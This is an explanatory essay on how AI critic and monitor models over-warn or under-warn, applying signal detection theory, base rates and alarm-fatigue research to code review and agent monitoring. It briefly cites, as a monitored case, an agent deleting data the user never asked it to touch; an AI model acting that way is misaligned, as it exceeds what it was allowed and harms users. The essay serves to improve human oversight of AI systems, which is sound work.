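# Over-warning by AI critics and monitors, and what it does to human oversight

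## What critic and monitor models do, and three ways their warnings become useless

A critic model is an AI model that reads a piece of work, usually another model's, and writes down what is wrong with it. A monitor model checks on AI agents, which are models that act through tools by running commands, editing files or sending data. It reads the record of what an agent did and flags conduct that a person should look at. AI developers use critics to check answers during training and to review code before it goes into a product, and they use monitors to watch agents that work for long stretches without supervision. The overseer is the person who receives the warnings and decides, with limited time, what to do about them.

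A critic or monitor over-warns when it warns so often, or distinguishes so little between problems, that a warning hardly changes what the overseer should believe. An overseer who notices this has a fairly good reason to stop reading the warnings, but will then miss the serious ones.

### One change to a program, from author to overseer

Code review is the clearest example of this arrangement. A programmer or coding agent changes a shared program and submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits that waits for approval before it joins the main code. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a product in which several agents then read the change and the surrounding code, each looking for a different class of bug. A verification step checks each possible bug against what the code actually does and discards those that fail. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity,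 and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. If none remain, it reports that it detected no issues. A review takes about twenty minutes on average.

A person then decides how to respond to the warning. Anthropic's AI reviewer doesn't approve or block pull requests, so a developer can fix the bug, dispute the comment, or merge the change anyway.

The overseer sees only the warnings that the system posts. OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub* describes a reviewer that posts only issues graded P0 or P1, the high-priority grades, unless a project's own instructions raise other issues to that level. A developer who gets no comments can conclude only that the reviewer found no high-priority issues, not that the change is fine.

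Companies use models as critics and monitors mostly because there is more output than people can read. When Anthropic launched its reviewer, it reported in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that code output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year, and that customers said many pull requests were skimmed when they needed a proper read. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day as of October 2025.

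The other, older reason is that answers can be hard to check. Developers train chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. This works only as well as the people can judge. OpenAI warned in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that as models improve, their remaining mistakes get subtler and the human raters miss them. It trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of code for the raters to use. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper behind CriticGPT, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report that contractors working without a model's help took a median of around fifty minutes to write one critique of one short answer.

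### A critique and a flag are different things to receive

In one of CriticGPT's published samples, ChatGPT was asked for a Python function that opens a file, given its path, but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT commented on that line that the check is insecure because someone could get around it with a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) or with a directory whose name begins the same way. The comment is right. For example, a file in "/safedir_old" passes the check.

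A written critique of this kind quotes the passage it objects to and makes a claim about it. The overseer can check the claim without having to trust the critic, which in this case takes perhaps a minute.

A monitor's flag usually gives much less information. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reads an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and that can stop the conversation when it detects a possible problem, such as the agent deleting data the user never asked it to touch. According to that documentation, a flag means that the agent's actions need review, but does not establish that the agent disobeyed anyone. The alert sent to a developer's own systems gives at most a category of concern, and sometimes no reason. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, the deletion may already have happened by the time it raises a flag.

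So the overseer has to do the work a critique would have done. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to read the findings where the product can show them, compare them with what they meant the agent to do, and review the recent changes and tool calls. Users who still can't tell whether it is safe to continue should leave the task stopped. Other monitors give a numerical severity score, and somebody has to choose the score above which a case goes to a person.

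Critic and monitor models overlap. OpenAI also runs AI judges over millions of past conversations, and these explain what went wrong and quote the evidence, much as a critic would. Some warnings go first to the AI being checked rather than to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewing agent that approves or denies risky actions one at a time. When it denies one, it sends its reasons to the working agent, which often finds a safer route without involving the user.

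### Counting warnings

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pull requests, 50 contain a serious bug. A critic either flags a pull request or gives no warning.

| | Serious bug | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic flags it | 40 hits | 190 false alarms | 230 |
| Critic stays silent | 10 misses | 760 correct silences | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The names of the four cells come from signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists developed for decisions under uncertainty. *Beyond detection rate*, a primer on the theory, uses the term "correct rejection" for the cell labelled "correct silence" in the table. The counts give four fractions.

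- The base rate is the share of all items that really have the fault: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
- The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the critic flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. Other fields call it recall or sensitivity.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the critic flags: 190 of 950, or 20%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 40 of 230, or about 17%. Medical papers call it positive predictive value.

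Even with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate, about five flags in six are wrong. Sound pull requests outnumber faulty ones nineteen to one, so false alarms on the sound ones far outnumber the hits.

Many clinical papers use "false alarm rate" or "false positive rate" for the share of *alarms* that are false. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* does this in a column headed "False Positive Rate", and *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring* uses the label in the same way. For the invented critic, that share is 190 of 230, or 83%, while its actual false-alarm rate is 20%. Medical usage also varies. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, which is about scans of a salivary gland, divides by the number of cases with nothing wrong. Meteorologists mix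 up the terms too. *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) corrects a paper that used "false alarm rate" in place of "false alarm ratio".

The counts also require knowing which pull requests are sound. Experimenters can arrange this in a test by planting bugs and including clean controls, which are items they already know to be sound, but in daily use nobody has this information. Anthropic puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each comment its reviewer posts, and ratings like these give some information about precision. They can't be used to calculate a hit rate because they don't cover the bugs the reviewer did not flag.

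A critic's measured accuracy also depends on whether its warnings are counted by pull request or by comment. A critique often contains several comments, and one may describe a real bug while another describes a bug that does not exist. That critique is a hit if counted by pull request, but one right warning and one wrong one if counted by comment. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by asking their raters separately whether a critique caught the known bug, whether it contained a nitpick, and whether it contained a "fake problem".

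### False, trivial and flat

Warnings can fail an overseer in three ways, and people tend to call all of them "noise".

**False warnings** report a problem that is not there. In another of CriticGPT's published samples, the model reviews a short encryption program written by a person. It objects that the program loads the library pycryptodome under the name "Crypto" when the library's preferred name is "Cryptodome". McAleese and colleagues note that at least one comment in this sample is a hallucinated bug without saying which. This comment appears to be one, because pycryptodome is designed to install as "Crypto", and a sister package uses the other name. A developer who read the comment would either change working code unnecessarily or have to check the library's documentation. Not every false warning is a hallucination. Trębacz and colleagues observe that many come from misreading what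 the programmer was trying to do.

**True but trivial warnings**, or nitpicks, are correct and still not worth the reader's time. The example Trębacz and colleagues give is a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook. They also write down what a reported finding is worth:

P(correct) × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − P(incorrect) × (cost of a false alarm)

If the critic is certainly right, the last term is zero, which leaves the harm avoided minus the effort of checking. Fixing the typo avoids almost no harm, and reading about it takes somebody's attention, so the total is negative even though the critic is correct. The result depends on where the typo is, and one in the published manual of a medical device might be worth a comment.

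**Flat warnings** give every issue the same severity. For example, CriticGPT's review of the "/safedir" function found a real security hole, but also complained that the code opens files only for reading and that it prints error messages which might reveal something sensitive. It described all three in the same language of vulnerabilities and risks, and ended with "These issues must be addressed for a more secure and robust implementation." McAleese and colleagues say that the sample overstates the lesser issues. A reader in a hurry can't tell that the security hole gives access to files the function was supposed to protect, while the complaint about read-only access concerns a feature nobody asked for.

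Presenting all warnings as equally serious can do harm even when every warning is justified. Anthropic's documentation shows a sample report with two findings in one file. One, marked "Important", is that a login token can refresh just as the user logs out, which leaves the old session active. The other, marked "Nit", is that a function returns zero when its input is malformed. Without those labels, the report wouldn't show a developer which bug should delay the release. Human reviewers had this problem well before there were AI critics. Google's *How to write code review comments* advises them to label minor remarks "Nit", "Optional" or "FYI", because authors may otherwise take every comment as mandatory.

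Precision can miss two of these faults entirely. If every true flag counts as right, a critic that posts forty accurate remarks about spelling scores 100%, and so does one that reports a security hole in the middle of those remarks. Both would score at or near zero if only flags for serious bugs counted as right, because the spelling remarks would then be false alarms. A precision figure therefore means little unless its publisher says what counted as right.

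### The critic that approves everything

At Google, a reviewer accepts a change by marking it "LGTM", for "looks good to me". A critic that gave this mark to all 1,000 pull requests above would find none of the 50 bugs, and its approval would leave the chance of a serious bug at 5%, the same as before the review. Yet it would raise no false alarms and would be correct about 950 of the pull requests, an accuracy of 95%, against 80% for the critic in the table.

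A critic that flags all 1,000 pull requests catches every bug, but only 5% of its flags are right, which is the base rate. Like the other critic, it gives the overseer no help in identifying which pull requests have bugs. This can happen even with a model that is good at telling faulty work from sound work (its discriminability) if its criterion, the amount of evidence it requires before it warns, is far too low or far too high.

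Constant flags irritate people, so somebody may complain, whereas constant approval is comfortable. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

### Alarm fatigue

Hospitals have long dealt with the irritating kind of warning. They call an alarm "nonactionable" if it needs no response, and *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* uses the term for both false alarms and nuisance alarms. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drop in oxygen that corrects itself within seconds. The monitor measured correctly, but the nurse had nothing to do. Some researchers separate such alarms from false ones, as *Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care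 data* does by calling them "clinically irrelevant true alarms". They are similar to a critic model's nitpicks.

People have alarm fatigue when they respond to alarms more slowly, or stop responding, after being exposed to many that require no action. The term has no agreed definition, and *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) proposes a working one that also includes sensory overload and emotional strain.

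## How to measure what a warning tells the overseer

A critic may flag too much because it is bad at telling faulty work from sound work, or because it is good at this but warns on very little evidence. The first problem requires a better model, but the second requires only a different warning threshold. An overseer who receives many wrong flags can't easily tell which problem the critic has. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure for each.

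### Two curves and a threshold

The theory assumes that a critic reduces everything it notices about an output to a single quantity, suspicion. Faulty outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound code looks odd and some faulty code looks normal. A chart of how often each level of suspicion occurs therefore has two overlapping humps, one for sound outputs and another, further to the right, for faulty ones. The critic flags every output whose suspicion exceeds a threshold. The hit rate is the share of the faulty hump beyond the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the sound hump beyond it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The critic can catch more faults while raising fewer false alarms only if the humps overlap less.

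In the simplest version both humps are bell curves with the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of distance. Put zero at the centre of the sound hump, d′ at the centre of the faulty hump, and the threshold at k. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. If a share F of the sound hump lies beyond the threshold, then k = −z(F). If a share H of the faulty hump lies beyond it, then z(H) = d′ − k. Substituting for k gives the discriminability:

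d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between the humps. That distance is k − d′/2, which works out as:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

These formulas appear in Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. A critic with c = 0 has no bias toward or against warning, a negative c means it is biased toward warning, and a positive c means it is biased against warning.

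The sign of c depends on what a study treats as the signal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to language models that oversee other models' recommendations, treats a flawed recommendation as the signal, so a model that rejects too much has a negative c. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) treats a correct answer as the signal and acceptance as the "yes" response, so a judge that rejects too much has a positive c.

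### Three critics

Suppose that a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 have a serious fault, and that three invented critics check all of them.

| | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.985 | 0.95 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.348 | 0.95 |
| d′ | 2.56 | 2.56 | 0 |
| c | 0 | −0.89 | −1.64 |
| Outputs flagged | 180 | 412 | 950 |
| Precision | 50% | 24% | 10% |
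| Faulty share of unflagged outputs | 1.2% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 9 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Information per output | 0.21 bits | 0.13 bits | 0 bits |

Critics A and B are equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. B warns on less evidence, so it catches eight or nine more faults but gives the overseer about 223 more false alarms. If its developer raised the threshold, B would perform like A. Critic C needs a better model, because it flags 95% of outputs whether they are faulty or sound, and no threshold can fix that. If C flagged only 180 outputs, about 18 would be faulty and 162 sound, so its precision would still be 10%.

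Simpler scores are badly misleading for these critics. Critic A is right about 900 of the 1,000 outputs, but so is a critic that never warns. A test with only faulty outputs would rank B first with 98.5%, C second with 95%, and A last. Wixted (2026) describes the same problem in memory experiments in *Signal Detection Theory*. Someone who says they recognise all 25 faces from a list may have an excellent memory, or may have amnesia and a habit of saying yes, and only a test that includes new faces can distinguish the two. He also describes two people who score 84% and 74% on such a test but have exactly the same d′.

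A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Critics A and B sit at different points on one curve. A critic that approves everything sits at the bottom left corner of the chart and a critic that flags everything sits at the top right, whatever their abilities. Critic C lies on the diagonal between those corners, as does any critic that flags at random. The area under the curve measures discriminability across all thresholds. It is 0.5 for C and about 0.965 for A and B so, given one faulty and one sound output, A would rate the faulty one as more suspicious about 96 times in 100.

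The same workforce can have both inconsistent thresholds and poor accuracy. In the 1970s the US Air Force carried 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) plots the results for 121 technicians who used ultrasound, and the points cover nearly the whole ROC chart. Some technicians flagged almost nothing and others almost everything, so nobody was controlling their thresholds. Accuracy also varied by base, with average ROC areas from about 0.95 down to 0.55, barely better than chance. An agreed threshold would have helped the accurate bases, but technicians at the weak ones had to learn what the accurate technicians were looking at.

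The claim that A and B are equally able depends on the bell curves having the same width. If the widths differ, d′ changes when the threshold moves, and a single pair of rates can't reveal this. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that checking requires graded answers, such as a confidence score for each output, because each cut-off on the scale then gives another pair of rates. Perfect scores are also a problem, since a hit rate of 1 has an infinite z. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of faulty items and to the number of sound items, before calculating the rates.

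A threshold is easy to move when the critic gives a score. A critic that only writes text has no obvious setting for this, and the settings it does have may change more than its readiness to warn. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models at different temperatures in 168,000 trials of factual discrimination. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, shifted the criterion but also changed how well the models discriminated. A developer who rewrites a critic's instructions to make it warn less therefore has to measure both rates again.

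### What one flag is worth

An overseer looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is that this output is faulty. That is the precision, and Bayes' rule gives it from the base rate p and the two rates of the critic:

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The rule is easier to use with odds. One output in ten is faulty, so the odds of a fault before any warning are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, H ÷ F. For Critic A the ratio is 9, which makes the odds even. For Critic B it is 2.8, which gives odds of about 0.31 to 1, or a probability of 24%. For Critic C it is 1, so a flag should not change what the overseer believes.

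Precision changes whenever the mix of work changes, but the likelihood ratio is a property of the critic, at least while the faults stay about as hard to spot. Silence also has a likelihood ratio, (1 − H) ÷ (1 − F). It is 0.11 for A and 0.02 for B, so B's silence is more reassuring. One in 82 of the outputs that A passes is faulty, compared with about one in 390 for B. When a critic warns readily, its warnings are weak evidence of a fault but its silence is strong evidence that there isn't one, so an overseer who has stopped reading B's flags could still make good use of the outputs it doesn't flag.

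Mutual information combines flags and silences in one number. It measures how much uncertainty the critic removes, on average, about whether an output is faulty. The uncertainty about something with probability x is h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x), in bits, where a fair coin has 1 bit. An output with a 10% chance of being faulty has 0.47 bits. The critic's contribution is what remains after subtracting the average uncertainty the overseer still has on seeing a flag or a silence:

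- Critic A: 0.47 − (0.18 × 1.00) − (0.82 × 0.095) ≈ 0.21 bits
- Critic B: 0.47 − (0.41 × 0.79) − (0.59 × 0.026) ≈ 0.13 bits
- Critic C: 0.47 − (0.95 × 0.47) − (0.05 × 0.47) = 0 bits

This is perhaps the most direct measure of over-warning, but it ignores the consequences of errors. It also scores a critic that is reliably wrong as highly as one that is reliably right. A critic that flagged 10% of the faulty outputs and 90% of the sound ones would score 0.21 bits, the same as Critic A, because an overseer who noticed the pattern could reverse its judgments.

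### Where the threshold should be

Critic B's setting may be right if a missed fault could kill somebody, since catching eight more faults could justify 223 extra false alarms.

At any level of suspicion, the height of the faulty hump divided by the height of the sound hump says how strongly that exact level points to a fault. Call this ratio L. (The likelihood ratio of a flag is different, because it averages over everything beyond the threshold.) The odds that an output is faulty are then L × p/(1 − p). Flagging is worthwhile when those odds, multiplied by what is at stake if the output is faulty, exceed what is at stake if it is sound. So the best threshold lies where:

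L = [(1 − p) / p] × [(benefit of a correct silence + cost of a false alarm) / (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)]

Swets and colleagues credit this formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. L is also the slope of the ROC curve at the chosen point. OpenAI's formula for the value of a review comment accounts for similar stakes.

With one output in ten faulty, the first bracket is 9. Critic A's threshold, where L = 1, is right if the stakes on a faulty output are nine times those on a sound one. In a worked screening example from the National Academies, the disease affects 10% of the population, the stake for a healthy patient is a tenth of the stake for a sick one, and the best slope is 0.90, close to Critic A's L of 1. Critic B's threshold, where L is about 0.1, would be right if the stakes on a faulty output were some 88 times as large. If an overseer has to choose between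 A and B at their current thresholds, B is better once a miss does more harm than about 26 false alarms. If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, both critics warn too readily. At the best setting, a critic would then flag about 81 outputs, 66 of them faulty, and miss 34 faults.

People often leave a threshold unchanged after the reasons for it have changed. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose makers chose the thresholds when the tests were used to screen donated blood, and a false alarm meant wasting a pint of blood. The thresholds did not change when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people, for whom a false alarm is much worse. They also did not vary between groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If the consequences of right and wrong results were the same for every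 group, that difference would move the best L from about 3,000 to nearly 1.

### When faults are rare

Serious misconduct by an AI agent is presumably much rarer than one case in ten. If it occurs in 1 of 10,000 records, a monitor with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.001 will flag 90 of the 100 bad records in a million, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. With a d′ of 4.4 and a likelihood ratio of 900, this monitor is a far better detector than Critic A. But its precision is about 8%, lower than that of Critic C, whose warnings carried no information because it flagged everything.

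For half its flags to be right, this monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 9 in 100,000. Critic A, with its false-alarm rate of 10%, would raise about 100,000 flags on the same million records, and 90 would be right. When faults are this rare, no threshold makes a fairly good critic like A useful. With the stakes still at nine to one, the formula now gives an L of about 1,100. On the bell-curve model, Critic A at that setting catches 7 of the 100 bad records, and its weighted total of misses and false alarms is only about 4% lower than with no monitor.

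Stefan Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to the automatic search of computer logs for break-ins. He imagined an installation with a few dozen users, one security officer, and a million log records and two attempted intrusions a day. He assumed that each intrusion touches about ten records, so the system judges 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and a precision of about 2%. The hit rate affects precision far less. At the stricter false-alarm rate, cutting the hit rate from 100% to 70% lowers precision only from 66% to 58%.

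The probabilities were his own assumptions, as he acknowledged. In a longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he compared the requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. Some detectors that look for known attack patterns came close to the target, though he doubted how far their results would apply to real networks. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would produce more log records without a proportional increase in intrusions. The same could well happen with AI agents, which will take more harmless actions as people use them more.

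When problems are rare, an overseer learns almost nothing from the absence of a warning. Axelsson noted that if there is no alarm, the chance that nothing is wrong stays near 100% whatever the detector's hit rate.

A second test helps, but sometimes less than people hope. Swets and colleagues cite estimates for screening a company's employees for HIV, with about 3 in 1,000 infected. Among those who tested positive on both the screening test and the more expensive confirmatory test, the probability of infection was 0.13, so about six in seven would not have the virus. Security teams face a similar problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for waiting before responding.

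### The overseer and the critic as one system

The number of faults the overseer and critic catch together matters more than how well the critic does alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled such pairs in factories, aircraft cockpits and power-plant control rooms. In their model, an automatic alarm monitors a noisy channel and alerts a human operator, who monitors another noisy channel and makes the final decision. Each has its own threshold, and the channels are partly correlated, so the same misleading evidence can sometimes lead both to err. Designers usually chose the setting that gave the alarm the best hit and false-alarm rates. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best one for the pair, and that fitting it to the operator's workload could improve the pair's performance a lot.

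Whether Critic A or Critic B is more useful depends on how many outputs the overseer has time to check. Suppose the overseer can check 200 of the 1,000 outputs and recognises every fault in the ones they check. With Critic A, the overseer checks all 180 flagged outputs and finds 90 faults. With Critic B, the overseer gets through fewer than half of the 412 flagged outputs and finds about 48 faults, even though B flagged more faults than A. With Critic C, the overseer finds 20, the same number as in 200 outputs chosen at random. If the overseer has time for 400 outputs, they find about 96 faults with B and 93 with A.

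Real overseers also make mistakes, and a flag should change how much evidence they require before they decide there is a fault. A flag from Critic A raises the odds of a fault from 1 to 9 to even, so the overseer should require a ninth as much evidence as before. A flag from Critic C should not change the amount required. According to earlier research cited in *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), people adjust the amount of evidence they require in the direction the aid suggests, but by less than they should.

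How much a warning tells the overseer also depends on how closely the critic's errors correlate with the overseer's own. Suppose that the overseer judges exactly as well as Critic A. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply, and an output that both consider faulty has a 90% chance of being so. If they always make the same errors, the overseer's agreement adds nothing, and the chance stays at 50%. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, draw the harsher lesson from Sorkin and Woods that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. They add that designers typically set thresholds low because they consider misses worse than false alarms.

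### What these measures miss in a written critique

These measures treat a warning as a yes or no about one item. Axelsson listed this as a limit of his own analysis, along with the difficulty of deciding how much data counts as one event, and both problems also apply to written critiques.

A critique can make several claims at once. Suppose a critic looks for five kinds of fault, and each search has an independent 10% chance of raising a false alarm on a sound output. The developer can truthfully report a false-alarm rate of 10% per search, but the overseer will see at least one false claim on 41% of sound outputs. Counting by claim doesn't solve this, because a false-alarm rate requires counting the times the critic was right not to object, and nobody can say how many those were in 200 lines of code. The number of false claims per sound output is easier to count and closer to what the overseer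 experiences.

The location of a warning also matters, because a critic that misses the real bug in a faulty program may still object to a harmless line, and a count by output would record that as a hit. In the five-search example, this would happen by luck on up to 41% of the faulty outputs where the critic missed the real bug. An evaluator can avoid this error by crediting only claims that describe the known fault in the right place.

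Severity is harder to include. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) explains that the standard theory sorts events into two categories that don't overlap, signal and noise, so an evaluator has to decide whether a typo counts as a fault. The fuzzy version lets both the event and the response have a degree. If a typo is 0.1 of a fault and a critic reports it at full strength, the report counts as 0.1 of a hit and 0.9 of a false alarm. A critic that labels the typo as minor can avoid most of the false-alarm score. The fuzzy version can therefore penalise a critic for reporting every fault at the same strength, which ordinary hit and false-alarm rates can't, but someone still has to decide how serious each fault is.

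### Clean controls and the swap test

An evaluator can measure a false-alarm rate only on clean controls, which are outputs or records known to have no problems. If a critic raises no false alarms on 50 controls, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. In general, when there are no false alarms, the upper limit is about three divided by the number of controls. A limit of 6% is adequate for a code critic if about 10% of the outputs it reviews are flawed. But to show that a monitor raises fewer than 1 false alarm in 10,000 records, an evaluator needs to run it on about 30,000 records known to be harmless without it flagging any.

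The controls also have to be free of faults. If some contain faults that nobody noticed, a good critic will find them, and its correct warnings will be counted as false alarms. Using the same critic to help screen the controls would bias the test, because the critic would be scored partly against its own judgments. Swets and colleagues warn of this problem in medicine, where a scan that helps to settle the true diagnosis looks more accurate than it is.

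A critic can also write much the same critique of every output, which can't be detected by counting flags without examining their text. An evaluator can check for this with a swap test, which means taking a critique of one output and judging whether it would apply equally well to a different output from a similar task. "Consider adding more robust error handling" applies to nearly any program, while CriticGPT's remark that a directory check can be fooled by a name with the same beginning applies only to code with that mistake.

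An evaluator can measure how much specific information critiques contain by showing a judge one critique and two outputs at a time and asking which output the critique was written about. A judge who is right only half the time is guessing, so the critiques have nothing specific that the judge can use. Because the judge must choose one output every time, a general tendency to say yes can't affect the score. Wixted recommends forced choices like this to researchers who want to measure performance without worrying about a criterion, meaning how much evidence a judge needs before saying yes.

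A critique can pass the test too easily by mentioning a function name that appears in only one of the programs. A stricter comparison uses a faulty output and a copy with only the fault repaired, so that the names and style match. The evaluator asks the critic to review both versions without saying which is which. If the critic raises the same objections to both, with the same severity, the fault did not influence its critiques.

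## What pushes a critic toward warning about everything, or about nothing

Developers seldom set a critic's warning threshold directly; it results from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many critiques, a formula called the reward scores each one, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. The rule for the best threshold therefore also predicts whether training will push a critic to warn more or less, with the share of faulty items in the training set replacing the base rate and the reward replacing the stakes. Both may differ from the base rate and stakes in the work the critic later checks.

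This prediction assumes that training finds the best strategy for earning the reward, which it often doesn't. The prediction also covers only the decision to flag. A critic can give the right verdict every time and still invent its reasons, and invented reasons have separate causes.

### Training sets in which nearly everything is faulty

Suppose a developer continues training Critic A, which catches 90% of faults with a 10% false-alarm rate, on a set in which nine items in ten are faulty, and rewards every correct verdict equally. The threshold that earns the most reward is now where L is 1/9, which gives a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 34%. These rates are almost exactly those of Critic B. When only one output in ten is faulty, about three-quarters of Critic B's flags are wrong.

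Only the criterion has moved in this example. If the training set had no sound items at all, a critic could get full reward by flagging everything, and nothing would teach it to tell sound work from faulty work. Its discriminability could then fall too.

Such sets are easy to build by accident, because developers want to teach critics about faults. CriticGPT, for example, learned from code that contractors had inserted bugs into. *RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) took precautions when training critics of maths solutions. It dropped problems that the solving model always got right or always got wrong, and kept at most one right and one wrong solution to each remaining problem. Its experiments vary the reward but not this mix, so they don't show what effect a lopsided set would have had.

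When most solutions in a test set are wrong, a high accuracy score can hide a critic's tendency to reject everything. In a preliminary experiment, Tang and colleagues trained a critic on about 10,000 examples and tested it on solutions to AIME 2025, a hard American maths contest. Its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% for the untrained model. But the model that wrote the solutions gets only 14.4% of these problems right. If the test solutions were right at the same rate, a critic that rejected every one would have scored about 86%.

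### Learning from examples alone

A critic can also drift toward approving everything. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve maths problems and to follow each step of its solution with a short critique and a score, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. They began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate 5,056 examples with critiques by GPT-5. The resulting model approved 98.8% of its correct final answers but caught only 11.4% of its wrong ones. It rejected 4% of its answers overall, although 27% were wrong.

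Reinforcement learning then shifted the balance. Xu and colleagues rewarded the model for right answers and for following the format. The full version added a critique reward of 1 whenever the model scored its own final answer correctly. The last two columns are calculated from their average rates on five sets of problems, treating a wrong answer as the signal to detect.

| Training | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
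|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 11.4% | 1.2% | 1.05 | 1.73 |
| Reinforcement learning without the critique reward | 21.2% | 4.3% | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| Reinforcement learning with the critique reward | 42.6% | 10.2% | 1.08 | 0.73 |

Compared with training on examples alone, the critique reward nearly quadrupled the share of wrong answers the model caught. But d′, averaged over the five sets, hardly changed, so the model mostly became more likely to object, whether an answer was right or wrong. When the individual answers are pooled instead, d′ rises from 0.85 to 1.10, so the model may also have become somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is rough because each version judged its own answers, and only 54% of the examples-only model's answers came with a readable verdict, against 78% of the final model's. The final model still under-warned, rejecting 21%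 of its answers when 29% were wrong.

Imitation probably makes a critic so approving because it teaches the model to produce likely text, and most steps in a typical solution are right, so the most likely comment on any step is an approving one. Xu and colleagues may have added to this through their choice of examples, because they discarded solutions above a certain length, and long solutions are often failed ones.

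Models that nobody trained as critics can also warn too little. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, asked 14 general-purpose models to judge model-written comments on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Human experts had already marked the comments by six of the 14 models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy still looked respectable because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid.

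Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. These rates give a d′ of 1.07. A judge that accepted 96% of valid comments and caught 25% of invalid ones would have a d′ of 1.08. Gemini seems to have had a lower threshold for rejecting comments than the other models, but no better judgment. All 14 models are well behind those of late 2026, and a comparison like this can't show which part of their training made them agreeable.

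### Rewards for finding every issue

A developer who wants thorough critiques may reward the critic for each real issue it finds, or for the share of known issues it mentions. Neither reward penalizes wrong or trivial comments, so even a comment with a 1% chance of matching a known issue adds to the expected reward. The critic therefore maximizes its reward by writing down everything it can think of. Its threshold for including a comment falls toward zero, and the critique fills with nitpicks and guesses.

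Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* while training judge models, which compare two answers, criticise both and choose the better one. They wanted to reward critiques that resemble human critiques, and considered three measures of resemblance. Recall is the share of the person's points that the model also made, and precision is the share of the model's points that the person also made. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

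Suppose a person made two points about an answer. A model that writes two comments, one of which matches a point, scores 50% on precision, recall and F1. A model that writes twenty comments and covers both points scores 100% on recall, but only 10% on precision and 18% on F1.

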